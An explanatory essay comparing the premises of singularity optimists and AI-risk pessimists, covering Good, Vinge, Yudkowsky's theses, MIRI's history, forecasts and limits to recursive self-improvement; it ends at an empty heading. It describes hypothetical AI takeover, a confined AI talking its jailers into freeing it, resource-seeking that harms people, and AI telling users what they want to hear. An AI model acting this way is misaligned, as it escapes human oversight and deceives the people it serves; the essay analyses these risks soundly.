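# Which premises divide benign-singularity optimists from AI-risk pessimists

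## The two camps and how they separated

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for anyone to foresee. Most versions of the prediction depend on superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. People who expect superintelligence soon disagree sharply about what will follow. Benign-singularity optimists expect it to go well for humans or their descendants, ending most disease and scarcity and perhaps freeing people from the limits of the human body. AI-risk pessimists expect superintelligence at about the same time, but think catastrophe is likely unless present methods or plans change. Forecast sceptics belong to neither camp, because they doubt that superintelligence is near or that it would be very powerful.

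Much of the disagreement concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend, or to act as if it did. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gives social media feeds as an example of failed alignment. Their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling, but they do it by exploiting short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. Altman's standard is stricter than the usual definition. He wants systems that reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, which an AI could fail to do even if it served its makers perfectly.

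### Good and Vinge

Both camps take their central argument from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

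Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also called the machine the last invention humans would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. The omission matters because Good was relying on the machine to tell humans how to control it, which helps only if the machine is cooperative to begin with.

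Barrat also found that Good later became pessimistic. In a short autobiography written for an award ceremony in 1998, when he was eighty-two, Good suspected that "survival" in his famous sentence should now read "extinction". He wrote that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. In the passage Barrat prints, Good does not withdraw his forecast of an intelligence explosion. The reason he gave for changing his mind about its outcome was rivalry between nations, not a new discovery about machine minds.

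The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its name. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. It might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

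Vinge did not believe that anyone could prevent the singularity, since a country that banned the research would only hand the advantage to another. He also did not believe that confinement would work, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later offer them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able, and competition would then favour machines without them.

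Vinge described both a bad ending and a good one. In the bad one humanity might die out, though he found it more frightening that humans might be treated the way people treat animals. In the good one humans become their own successors and live for as long as the universe permits, and those who prefer not to change are treated kindly. Either camp can fairly quote him, because he would not choose between the two endings and suspected that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

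### One word, three claims

By 2007 the word "singularity" had spread widely enough to cause confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, separated three meanings in a short essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007). For each school he gave a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who extrapolate from their own past expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
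| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could predict what such a mind will do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; once technology improves intelligence, the loop closes | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent runs rapidly to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

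The threshold in the last strong claim comes from nuclear chain reactions, and small differences around it change the outcome. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If each leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round contains about 117 improvements, and the rounds keep growing until physical limits stop them.

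Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts two schools. The event-horizon school holds that such predictions are impossible, and the explosion school expects progress to outpace the old curve. Yudkowsky also complained about a fourth meaning he found among newspaper readers, that "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" is coming. This version can't be disputed because it has no premises.

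The schools do not line up with the camps. Good and Yudkowsky belong to the same school, but Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building the machine. People also mix the schools. Altman opens his essay by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", then predicts with some confidence that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. The strong event-horizon claim rules out such predictions. He describes AI tools that speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is Good's idea, and ends up with "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's. Such an essay can be right about a great deal, but a reader who agrees or disagrees with "the singularity" after reading it has not said which claim they mean.

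### Who is in which camp

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the best-known optimist. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans with computers around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives these dates alongside Altman's. Ben Goertzel builds software meant to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human thinking. He shares Kurzweil's hopes and for a time had a shorter schedule. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

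On the other side, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone, though they allow that better methods might one day prevent this. Soares became executive director of Yudkowsky's institute in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that no method will keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely, so the only option is not to build one.

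Altman belongs with the optimists, though less comfortably than he did. In July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that it would be "hugely positive", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. By December he said humanity was only "on the eve" of it, in a podcast interview that Sanders (2026) describes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He also said there that his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement with nothing going wrong for people was "not super-high", and he called for limits on how fast and how far it may go, which many pessimists would welcome. But doubting that nothing will go wrong is very different from thinking disaster likely, and in the same interview Altman also predicted much richer lives and an end to the common cold.

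The disagreement between the camps depends little on when they expect superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, like Altman, expects it soon. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he thanks Altman for the 2025 essay but objects that it tries to reassure people when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

Some prominent people fit neither camp. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other book to spread the fear of badly aligned AI, but the philosopher's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people might live if all goes well. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written at length about the diseases and poverty that powerful AI could end, and he also warns that it could cause a catastrophe. Both men treat the outcome as open. The chance each gives to a bad result, and what he thinks would change it, are better guides to his position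 than the tone of his latest book or essay.

### The institute they shared

For some years the two camps shared an institution. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but he soon changed his mind. The staff later left out this change, writing in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it had treated self-improving AI as a danger to human survival since its founding.

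In 2006 the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that regularly drew more than 800 people. The speaker lists on the *Singularity Summit* page of MIRI, as the institute was later named, include people from both camps. At the first Summit, Kurzweil spoke on whether takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would be hard or soft, and Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks. Yudkowsky presented his three schools at the second. In 2010 he sat on a panel with Goertzel and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year. Doubters also took part, including the science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil in 2008.

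Goertzel even held the title of Director of Research at the institute. By his own account, the only research he directed there was OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, whose start in 2008 the institute had funded jointly with his company. He gave up the title after the institute decided that OpenCog lay outside its focus, but he stayed on as an adviser. His 2010 essay describing this role rejects the institute's central fear but praises the Summits for their openness to dissent. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carries the essay on its site.

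The two camps formally separated through a sale. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012), a teaching organisation with Kurzweil as its chancellor, announced that it had bought the Summit and the institute's brand and web domain. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. He told supporters in the Singularity Institute newsletter that his staff had spent twelve years mostly building a movement and would now turn to research. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that is reliably good for humans.

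On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working under a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". The intellectual split is older than the institutional one, but these announcements do not show that it caused the sale. None of them mentions a quarrel over whether the singularity would go well, and the two organisations planned to produce some later Summits together. The sale left the word "singularity" with Kurzweil's side, and the pessimists have mostly spoken of "superintelligence" since. The shared past is also part of why the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group both camps in a single bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

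### People who reject the forecast

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks fears of human extinction from AI are badly mistaken, but his main reason differs from that of optimists like Kurzweil. He argues that today's language models lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence needs, so the field must first find new designs. He also expects engineers to build in safeguards when the time comes, as an optimist might, but his case against worrying now depends on his forecast that human-level AI must wait for those designs.

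Other sceptics doubt how powerful the machine would be more than when it would arrive. The writer Kevin Kelly argued that thinking faster does not make cells metabolise faster, so even a superintelligence would have to wait for slow experiments before it could greatly extend human life. Michael Anissimov, then the institute's media director, replied that a better mind could break such problems into parts and run many experiments at once. Horgan rejects the whole subject. In his introduction to the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he counted Yudkowsky among the smart people who believe things he finds preposterous. He had earlier taken the same position in a debate with Kurzweil.

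Sorting everyone by whether they worry obscures these people. It makes LeCun and Kurzweil both "optimists", although LeCun's objections, if correct, undermine Kurzweil's timetable as much as Yudkowsky's. It could also make Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, look like a pessimist, because he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that companies must make sure they stay in control of their AI. But he was disputing Altman's statement that the singularity had arrived.

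A hypothetical example shows why this error matters. Suppose a sceptic thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving within twenty years, and a 40% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. The sceptic's overall risk estimate is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. An optimist who puts those chances at 80% and 2.5% also gets 2%. A survey that measures only overall risk cannot distinguish them and would count both as optimists. If AI progress then convinces both that superintelligence is certain to arrive within the twenty years, the optimist's estimate rises to 2.5% and the sceptic's to 40%. The sceptic would now count as a pessimist, even though neither person has changed their beliefs about how a superintelligence would behave.

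## Writing both arguments as lists of premises

Optimists and pessimists who expect the same machines at about the same time must disagree about something other than the forecast. One way to find that disagreement is to write each argument as a list of premises, the separate claims that must all be true for the conclusion to follow. Most essays on the singularity instead give a conclusion, some vivid examples and a few reasons, so the reader has to work out the writer's unstated premises.

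### Goertzel's reconstruction

Ben Goertzel did this work for his opponents in 2010, in the essay on the IEET site. Commenters on his AGI project had told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety was much the same as killing everyone. He called their view the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea": anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for this. He therefore assembled one himself, from conversations and online material, with four ingredients:

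1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and it would probably soon turn into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff (a jump to superintelligence within days to months) is fairly likely, and humans have little hope of stopping it.
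4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel wrote that "the line of argument makes sense, if you accept the premises," then assessed them. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted that human value is fragile, since it has changed a great deal over time and already takes many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had clearly matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. He had no strong view on how a hard takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it was. He thought researchers would learn that by experimenting with early systems.

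Goertzel disagrees outright about fragility, but he mostly declines to give odds on takeoff and its results. That is enough to reject "highly likely", but not to expect a good outcome, so someone who stopped there would be undecided rather than optimistic. Later in the essay, he argues for going ahead because people die every day of diseases that AGI could help to cure, unaided humans may be unable to manage their other dangerous technologies, and nobody is going to halt technical progress. He also doubts that anyone could supply the proof his critics want, because it would depend on current physics, which may change, and on a mathematically exact definition of friendliness, which nobody has.

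Listing the premises also exposes a gap in the argument. The unfriendliness of a random mind matters only if building an AGI without a proof is something like drawing a mind at random. Goertzel did not challenge this assumption in 2010, but he did fifteen years later in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He granted that a random mind would probably not care about humans, but argued that nobody will build AGI by picking one, because developers will start their systems off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people. If he is right, the premise he found most plausible in 2010 is true but does not support the argument's conclusion.

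### MIRI's own list

Yudkowsky wrote *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* for MIRI's blog in May 2013, and it is close to what Goertzel had asked for. It never mentions Kurzweil, though some pessimists remember it as a reply to him. Yudkowsky's main worry was that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences, which he contrasted with the fear that bad people would get self-improving AI before good people did.

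Yudkowsky describes the theses as answers to "purely factual questions". The intelligence explosion thesis is a version of Good's loop: a sufficiently smart AI can use what it gains from quick steps, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing server time, to improve itself further, and it will reach a very high level of intelligence before those steps run out. The orthogonality thesis is that powerful and effective agents can have almost any set of preferences. His example is an AI that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The convergent instrumental goals thesis is that most final goals require some of the same intermediate ones. For example, filling a galaxy with either happy beings or paperclips takes matter and energy. An AI with no ill will towards people might therefore still take them apart for materials.

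The remaining theses concern human values. The complexity of value thesis is that even an idealised account of what people want has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest program that specifies it is long. A randomly generated goal is very unlikely to match it. The fragility of value thesis is that an AI whose values are nearly right may still produce a future with almost nothing of value in it. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling a phone number with nine of its ten digits right, which does not reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. He also imagines aliens who share almost all human values but hardly ever get bored, and who might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience with slightly different pixels.

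Yudkowsky draws two intermediate conclusions from the theses. One is that programmers cannot make a self-improving AI safe by giving it a list of goals that sound good. Because values are complex, the list will leave something out, and because they are fragile, the omission may destroy nearly everything of value. An AI told to make people happy might stimulate their pleasure centres as much as possible. He instead favours what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew everything it knew and understood their own decision-making.

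The other lemma is that Friendly AI is possible but takes a lot of extra work. It is possible because orthogonality allows good goals as well as bad ones. Part of the work is getting the goals right, but Yudkowsky thinks the bigger part is probably preserving them through as many as a billion successive self-modifications. An intelligence explosion might also begin with an AI too crude to preserve its own goals, such as one that rewrites itself by trying random variations and keeping the best.

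Yudkowsky's hope and his fear thus both depend on orthogonality. Proof that very intelligent machines cannot have arbitrary goals would rule out the paperclip maximiser, but it would also remove his reason for thinking that anyone can build a friendly superintelligence. Whether that would be good news depends on which goals remained possible.

The five theses, if true, imply only that Friendly AI is hard. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, a pessimist also needs a premise about what developers will do. Yudkowsky supplies part of it in his strategic implications, where he writes that projects careless about self-modification will by default have an advantage too large for casual altruism to overcome. His 2025 book with Soares limits its forecast to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped. The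 missing premise is therefore that someone will build superintelligence before anyone learns to control its goals.

Three AI entrepreneurs, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), still complained that there is "no standard argument to respond to", and wrote that the book comes closest to one. This is a little unfair to the 2013 list, which is short and clear. But the list stops before the conclusion that most people want to argue about, and it assigns no probabilities.

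### The optimist argument

Optimists have numbered their premises less often than pessimists, so a reader has to collect them from several writers who rely on rather different assumptions.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes intelligence and energy as the two things that have long limited human progress. If both become plentiful, and government is good, he argues, people can in theory have anything else. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks people can adapt to almost anything and points to the new work they found after the industrial revolution. He also expects the change to be gradual. Once superintelligence is cheap and widely available, he thinks society will make plenty of mistakes, some serious, and will learn from them.

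Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, focuses more on where AI comes from. He argues that each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market, and that people build AI to solve human problems, which gives them strong incentives to make it beneficial. He says AI will also reflect human values, because "in an important sense it will be us". He means this fairly literally, since he expects people to start connecting their brains to computers in the 2030s and to do most of their thinking outside biology by the end of that decade. As a precedent, he says that when he was young, most people around him thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and it has not happened.

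Goertzel also thinks that making an AI care about people is a big engineering job, but no harder than other big engineering jobs. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, host Liron Shapira suggested to him that it sounds hard. Goertzel compared it to raising children. He said developers should put compassion among the system's top-level goals, give it an architecture suited to understanding itself and others, and let it mature by doing useful work alongside people.

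Combining the three gives roughly this argument:

1. Superintelligence could end most disease and scarcity.
2. Change will be gradual enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them.
3. Developers will have strong reasons to make AI that benefits people.
4. AI will get its goals from human culture, or from the humans who merge with it, and will keep those goals as it improves.
5. Goals that are roughly right are good enough.
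6. Control of AI will be spread widely, so no small group can impose its own aims.
7. Holding back is dangerous too, because people will go on dying of curable diseases and inventing worse weapons.

Of the three, only Goertzel comes close to stating the premise that roughly right goals are good enough. Altman and Kurzweil also need this premise, unless they expect developers to get the goals exactly right.

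Each writer also relies on a premise he does not argue for. Altman's plan begins with solving alignment, but he doesn't make his cheerful forecasts for the 2030s conditional on it. He must believe that somebody will solve it in time, yet he gives no argument for this in the essay. Zvi's objection that things are not fine by default applies to this assumption. Learning from mistakes also requires that no early mistake is fatal.

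Kurzweil's market argument works only if buyers can recognise a harmful system before it becomes too powerful to withdraw. His own article gives reasons to doubt that they can, since he writes that humans will be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, and that AI telling people what it thinks they want to hear is a growing risk. A system that behaved well only while its customers could punish it would pass his market test. Armies are buyers too, and Kurzweil warns that an arms race could lead them to neglect alignment.

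Goertzel's missing premise is about who builds AGI first. He told Shapira that the mainstream AI industry is not building AGI in the way he thinks safe. He has a mathematical argument that a suitably designed, already compassionate AGI will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself, but he can make the argument rigorous only for systems well above human level. He has tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI with nasty goals would outgrow them. His good outcome therefore depends either on a project like his own building AGI first, which he thinks it can do, or on the large companies changing their approach. This is close to MIRI's demand in 2013 for a Friendly AI project with some advantage over its careless competitors.

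### When a premise counts as disputed

Few of these premises are worth arguing about at length. A premise counts as disputed only if one camp rejects it and replacing it with its opposite, while keeping the other premises the same, changes the conclusion.

Many familiar claims don't divide the two camps, because both accept them. Shapira divides the case for doom into whether a superintelligent AI can kill everyone and whether it will. Goertzel agreed at once that it can, and added that an AI below human level could do so if someone connected it to the wrong military systems. Goertzel also seems to more or less agree with MIRI about the orthogonality thesis, although he calls it "dishonest and misleading". Shapira separated three claims: that some possible mind combines extreme intelligence with terrible values, that such minds are common, and that people are going to build one. Goertzel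 thought the first was probably true, was less sure of the second, and said that what matters is what people will actually build. MIRI's thesis covers only what is possible, which is the first claim.

Swapping the two sides' positions on some other disputed claims would not reverse either forecast. For example, Goertzel doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. If he changed his mind, he would have one more reason for optimism, and a pessimist who came to share his doubt would still expect catastrophe, perhaps with more confidence. The question does affect what researchers should work on.

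The result can also differ from one optimist to another. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI, and he remains an optimist. The same speed would weaken Altman's argument much more, because it relies on society having time to adapt. The test is therefore safer to apply to a particular person's argument than to a whole camp.

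*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists many claims, each of which would defeat the argument for existential risk even if the rest of that argument held. It sorts them into five groups: superintelligence is not coming, it could not take over, it would not want to, people will solve the problem in time, and a takeover would be good. People who hold either of the first two views are forecast sceptics. Those who think superintelligence would not want to take over, or that people will solve the problem, are optimists about the facts, while those who would welcome a takeover have different values. According to the notes below the list, many sceptics rest their view on one point, but weaker versions of several positions can also combine into a case against worrying. Someone might conclude that the risk is small because AI will probably be fairly benign and engineers can probably fix most of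 the remaining problems, although neither belief would be enough alone. Swapping one premise at a time would miss such combinations, so it is worth swapping some pairs as well.

### Errors in drawing up the lists

The easiest mistake is to rely on an opponent's summary of an argument. Goertzel's reconstruction was careful, but it still differs from MIRI's list in important ways. He describes fragility as a tendency for roughly human values to drift away quickly, whereas Yudkowsky's thesis is that a small error can be ruinous even without drift. Goertzel's reply that human values have changed and survived therefore answers a different claim. He also says almost nothing about convergent instrumental goals, which explain why an indifferent AI would be dangerous. In 2025 Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible", but a reader pointed out in the comments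 that their claim was about AI built with something like current technology. A pessimist who thought Altman expects alignment to happen on its own would be making the same kind of mistake, since solving alignment is the first step in his plan.

Another mistake is to treat a possibility as a probability. This was Goertzel's main complaint in 2010, and it is fair against anybody who concludes that a paperclip maximiser will arrive because one is possible. Vague words make the mistake harder to see. In his reconstruction, AGI without a proof will *probably* have a hard takeoff, which will *probably* produce a superintelligence that does not keep humans around. If "probably" means 70% each time, the probability of disaster by this route is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is too low to call highly likely. To reach 90%, each step needs about 95%. Optimists make the same mistake when they go from saying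 that developers can raise a compassionate AI to saying that they will.

Some premises also mix facts with values. Yudkowsky calls his theses factual, but fragility is partly a judgement about which futures are worth having. Someone who would be content with the aliens' endless replay could reject it without disputing any prediction. Assessing the harm of delay likewise requires both the number of people who die each year and a value judgement about how to weigh those deaths against a chance of extinction. Sometimes the two sides share values. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of points on which the two seemed to agree, including that involuntary death is bad and that the right technology could prevent it.

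### The premises side by side

In the table, "disputed" means that a premise meets both conditions for at least one of the optimist arguments above.

| Premise | Pessimists | Optimists | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is likely to arrive soon | Accept | Accept | No |
| It could kill everyone | Accept | Goertzel accepts | No |
| Some possible minds combine great intelligence with terrible goals | Accept | Goertzel thinks it probably true | No |
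| People can enhance themselves by merging with technology | Muehlhauser accepts | Kurzweil and Goertzel accept | No |
| Competition tempts developers to neglect safety | Accept | Kurzweil and Goertzel accept it as a danger | No, except over how much it matters |
| The AI that people actually build will probably have goals that are bad for humans | Accept, for present methods | Kurzweil rejects; Goertzel rejects if the builders do it right | Yes |
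| Values that are nearly right can still ruin the outcome | Accept | Goertzel doubts it; Altman and Kurzweil need it to be false | Yes, partly over values |
| Change will be too fast for people to correct mistakes | Accept | Altman rejects; Goertzel expects a fast takeoff and a good result | Yes for Altman, less so for Goertzel |
| Somebody will solve alignment in time | Reject, unless methods or plans change | Altman assumes it | Yes |
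| Merging with AI will keep its goals in line with people's | Absent from MIRI's list | Kurzweil relies on it | Yes, if pessimists reject it |
| Delay costs more than the risk of going ahead | Reject | Goertzel accepts | Only over what to do, and partly over values |

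## Which forecasts the camps really share

In January 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel began their published dialogue with a list that Muehlhauser had drawn up of points on which they seemed to agree. Besides the points about death and human enhancement, these were:

- Powerful technologies have put humanity on a risky course, and people are unlikely to halt progress voluntarily.
- AGI is likely this century.
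- AGI will completely transform the world, "after a slow or hard takeoff".
- It might destroy humanity, but "if done wisely" it could be the best thing that ever happens to people.
- A good result will take careful effort.

Goertzel did not dispute the list and argued about rationality instead. But much of this agreement comes from loose wording. In 2012, "this century" left almost ninety years, and "slow or hard" covers every possible speed. To Goertzel, careful effort meant giving the AI a sound architecture and a good upbringing, while Muehlhauser's institute wanted to work out how to keep a self-modifying AI's goals stable before anyone built one. The list also omits the possibility of AI doing the research that produces better AI.

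A more recent list is much more specific. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributes a "superintelligence perspective" to many people who work on AI and AI safety. It consists of three claims:

1. Within a few years, AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, and this feedback will dramatically speed up progress.
2. The process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at nearly every cognitive task.
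3. These systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

None of the three claims is about whether the result will be good, so people in either camp could accept them all. Williams notes that each one combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He leans towards the sceptics but thinks their best arguments count only against the speed and scale. Even if enthusiasts are right about where AI is heading, self-improvement may be slower and superintelligence more uneven than they expect. Optimists and pessimists can likewise agree on all three directions but expect quite different speeds and scales.

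### Dates and milestones

Optimists are more willing to name years. In 2005, Kurzweil named 2029 and 2045. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has high hopes for AI in science and medicine, now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, October 2026). A few months earlier, he had forecast three to five years (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", November 2026).

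MIRI's staff give a vaguer forecast. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human arriving within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. This implies a range of about 2026 to 2045.

| Forecaster | What is supposed to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
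| Kurzweil | Merging of humans with computers | About 2045 |
| Hassabis | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Bensinger and colleagues | AI more capable than any human | Possibly 2026 or 2027; a moderate surprise if not by 2045 |

These dates refer to different events. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the merger of humans with AI, whereas Bensinger and colleagues expect systems with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. A pessimist could accept Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI and still disagree completely with him about what the world will be like in 2035.

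Some pessimists do name a year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario's authors as explaining that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication" and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and the next four years 12%, 10%, 8% and 6%, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total first passes 50%.

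In the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the AI kills people in mid-2030. But he mentions 2027 right after Alexander's odds of extinction and remarks that it is about six weeks away, so a reader could easily mistake 2027 for the predicted year of extinction.

The pessimists' argument applies whenever superintelligence arrives, provided that happens before someone learns to control its goals. Kurzweil's argument depends more on timing, because he expects people to start connecting their brains to computers in the 2030s. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, earlier than he forecasts, those connections would not exist yet, which would weaken one of his main reasons for expecting a good outcome.

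So far, AI progress has matched both camps' forecasts better than the sceptics'. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Williams cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

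These results are good evidence that AI will keep improving quickly, but weaker evidence about when superintelligence will come. They can't support one camp over the other, because both expected rapid progress.

### How the self-improvement loop works

Whether recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how quickly AI research gets harder. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, discusses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

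rate of intelligence change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that one more unit of intelligence takes. Suppose AI does all the research, so that effort grows in proportion to intelligence. There are then several possibilities:

- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
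- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic, which means that on paper it reaches infinity on a definite date.

Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. By comparison, ordinary exponential growth with one doubling every two years takes twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase.

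Thorstad thinks recalcitrance will rise. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by adding enough people and money to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem because the remaining discoveries are hard whoever looks for them.

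He also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better AI may depend on new chip factories and power supplies, which would take time to build even with faster thinking.

Rapid growth in one period also does not show that the growth will last. In a famous 1960 model that extended the trend in world population, the number of people became infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

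Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to show why growth would continue through many rounds of improvement. He does not claim that an explosion is impossible, and none of this shows that it is. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grew exponentially. That point is weaker now, because there is a candidate in the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Williams, this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. But developers have also been spending far more on chips and research, so good ideas could still be getting harder to find even though results have grown exponentially.

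### Evidence from inside Anthropic

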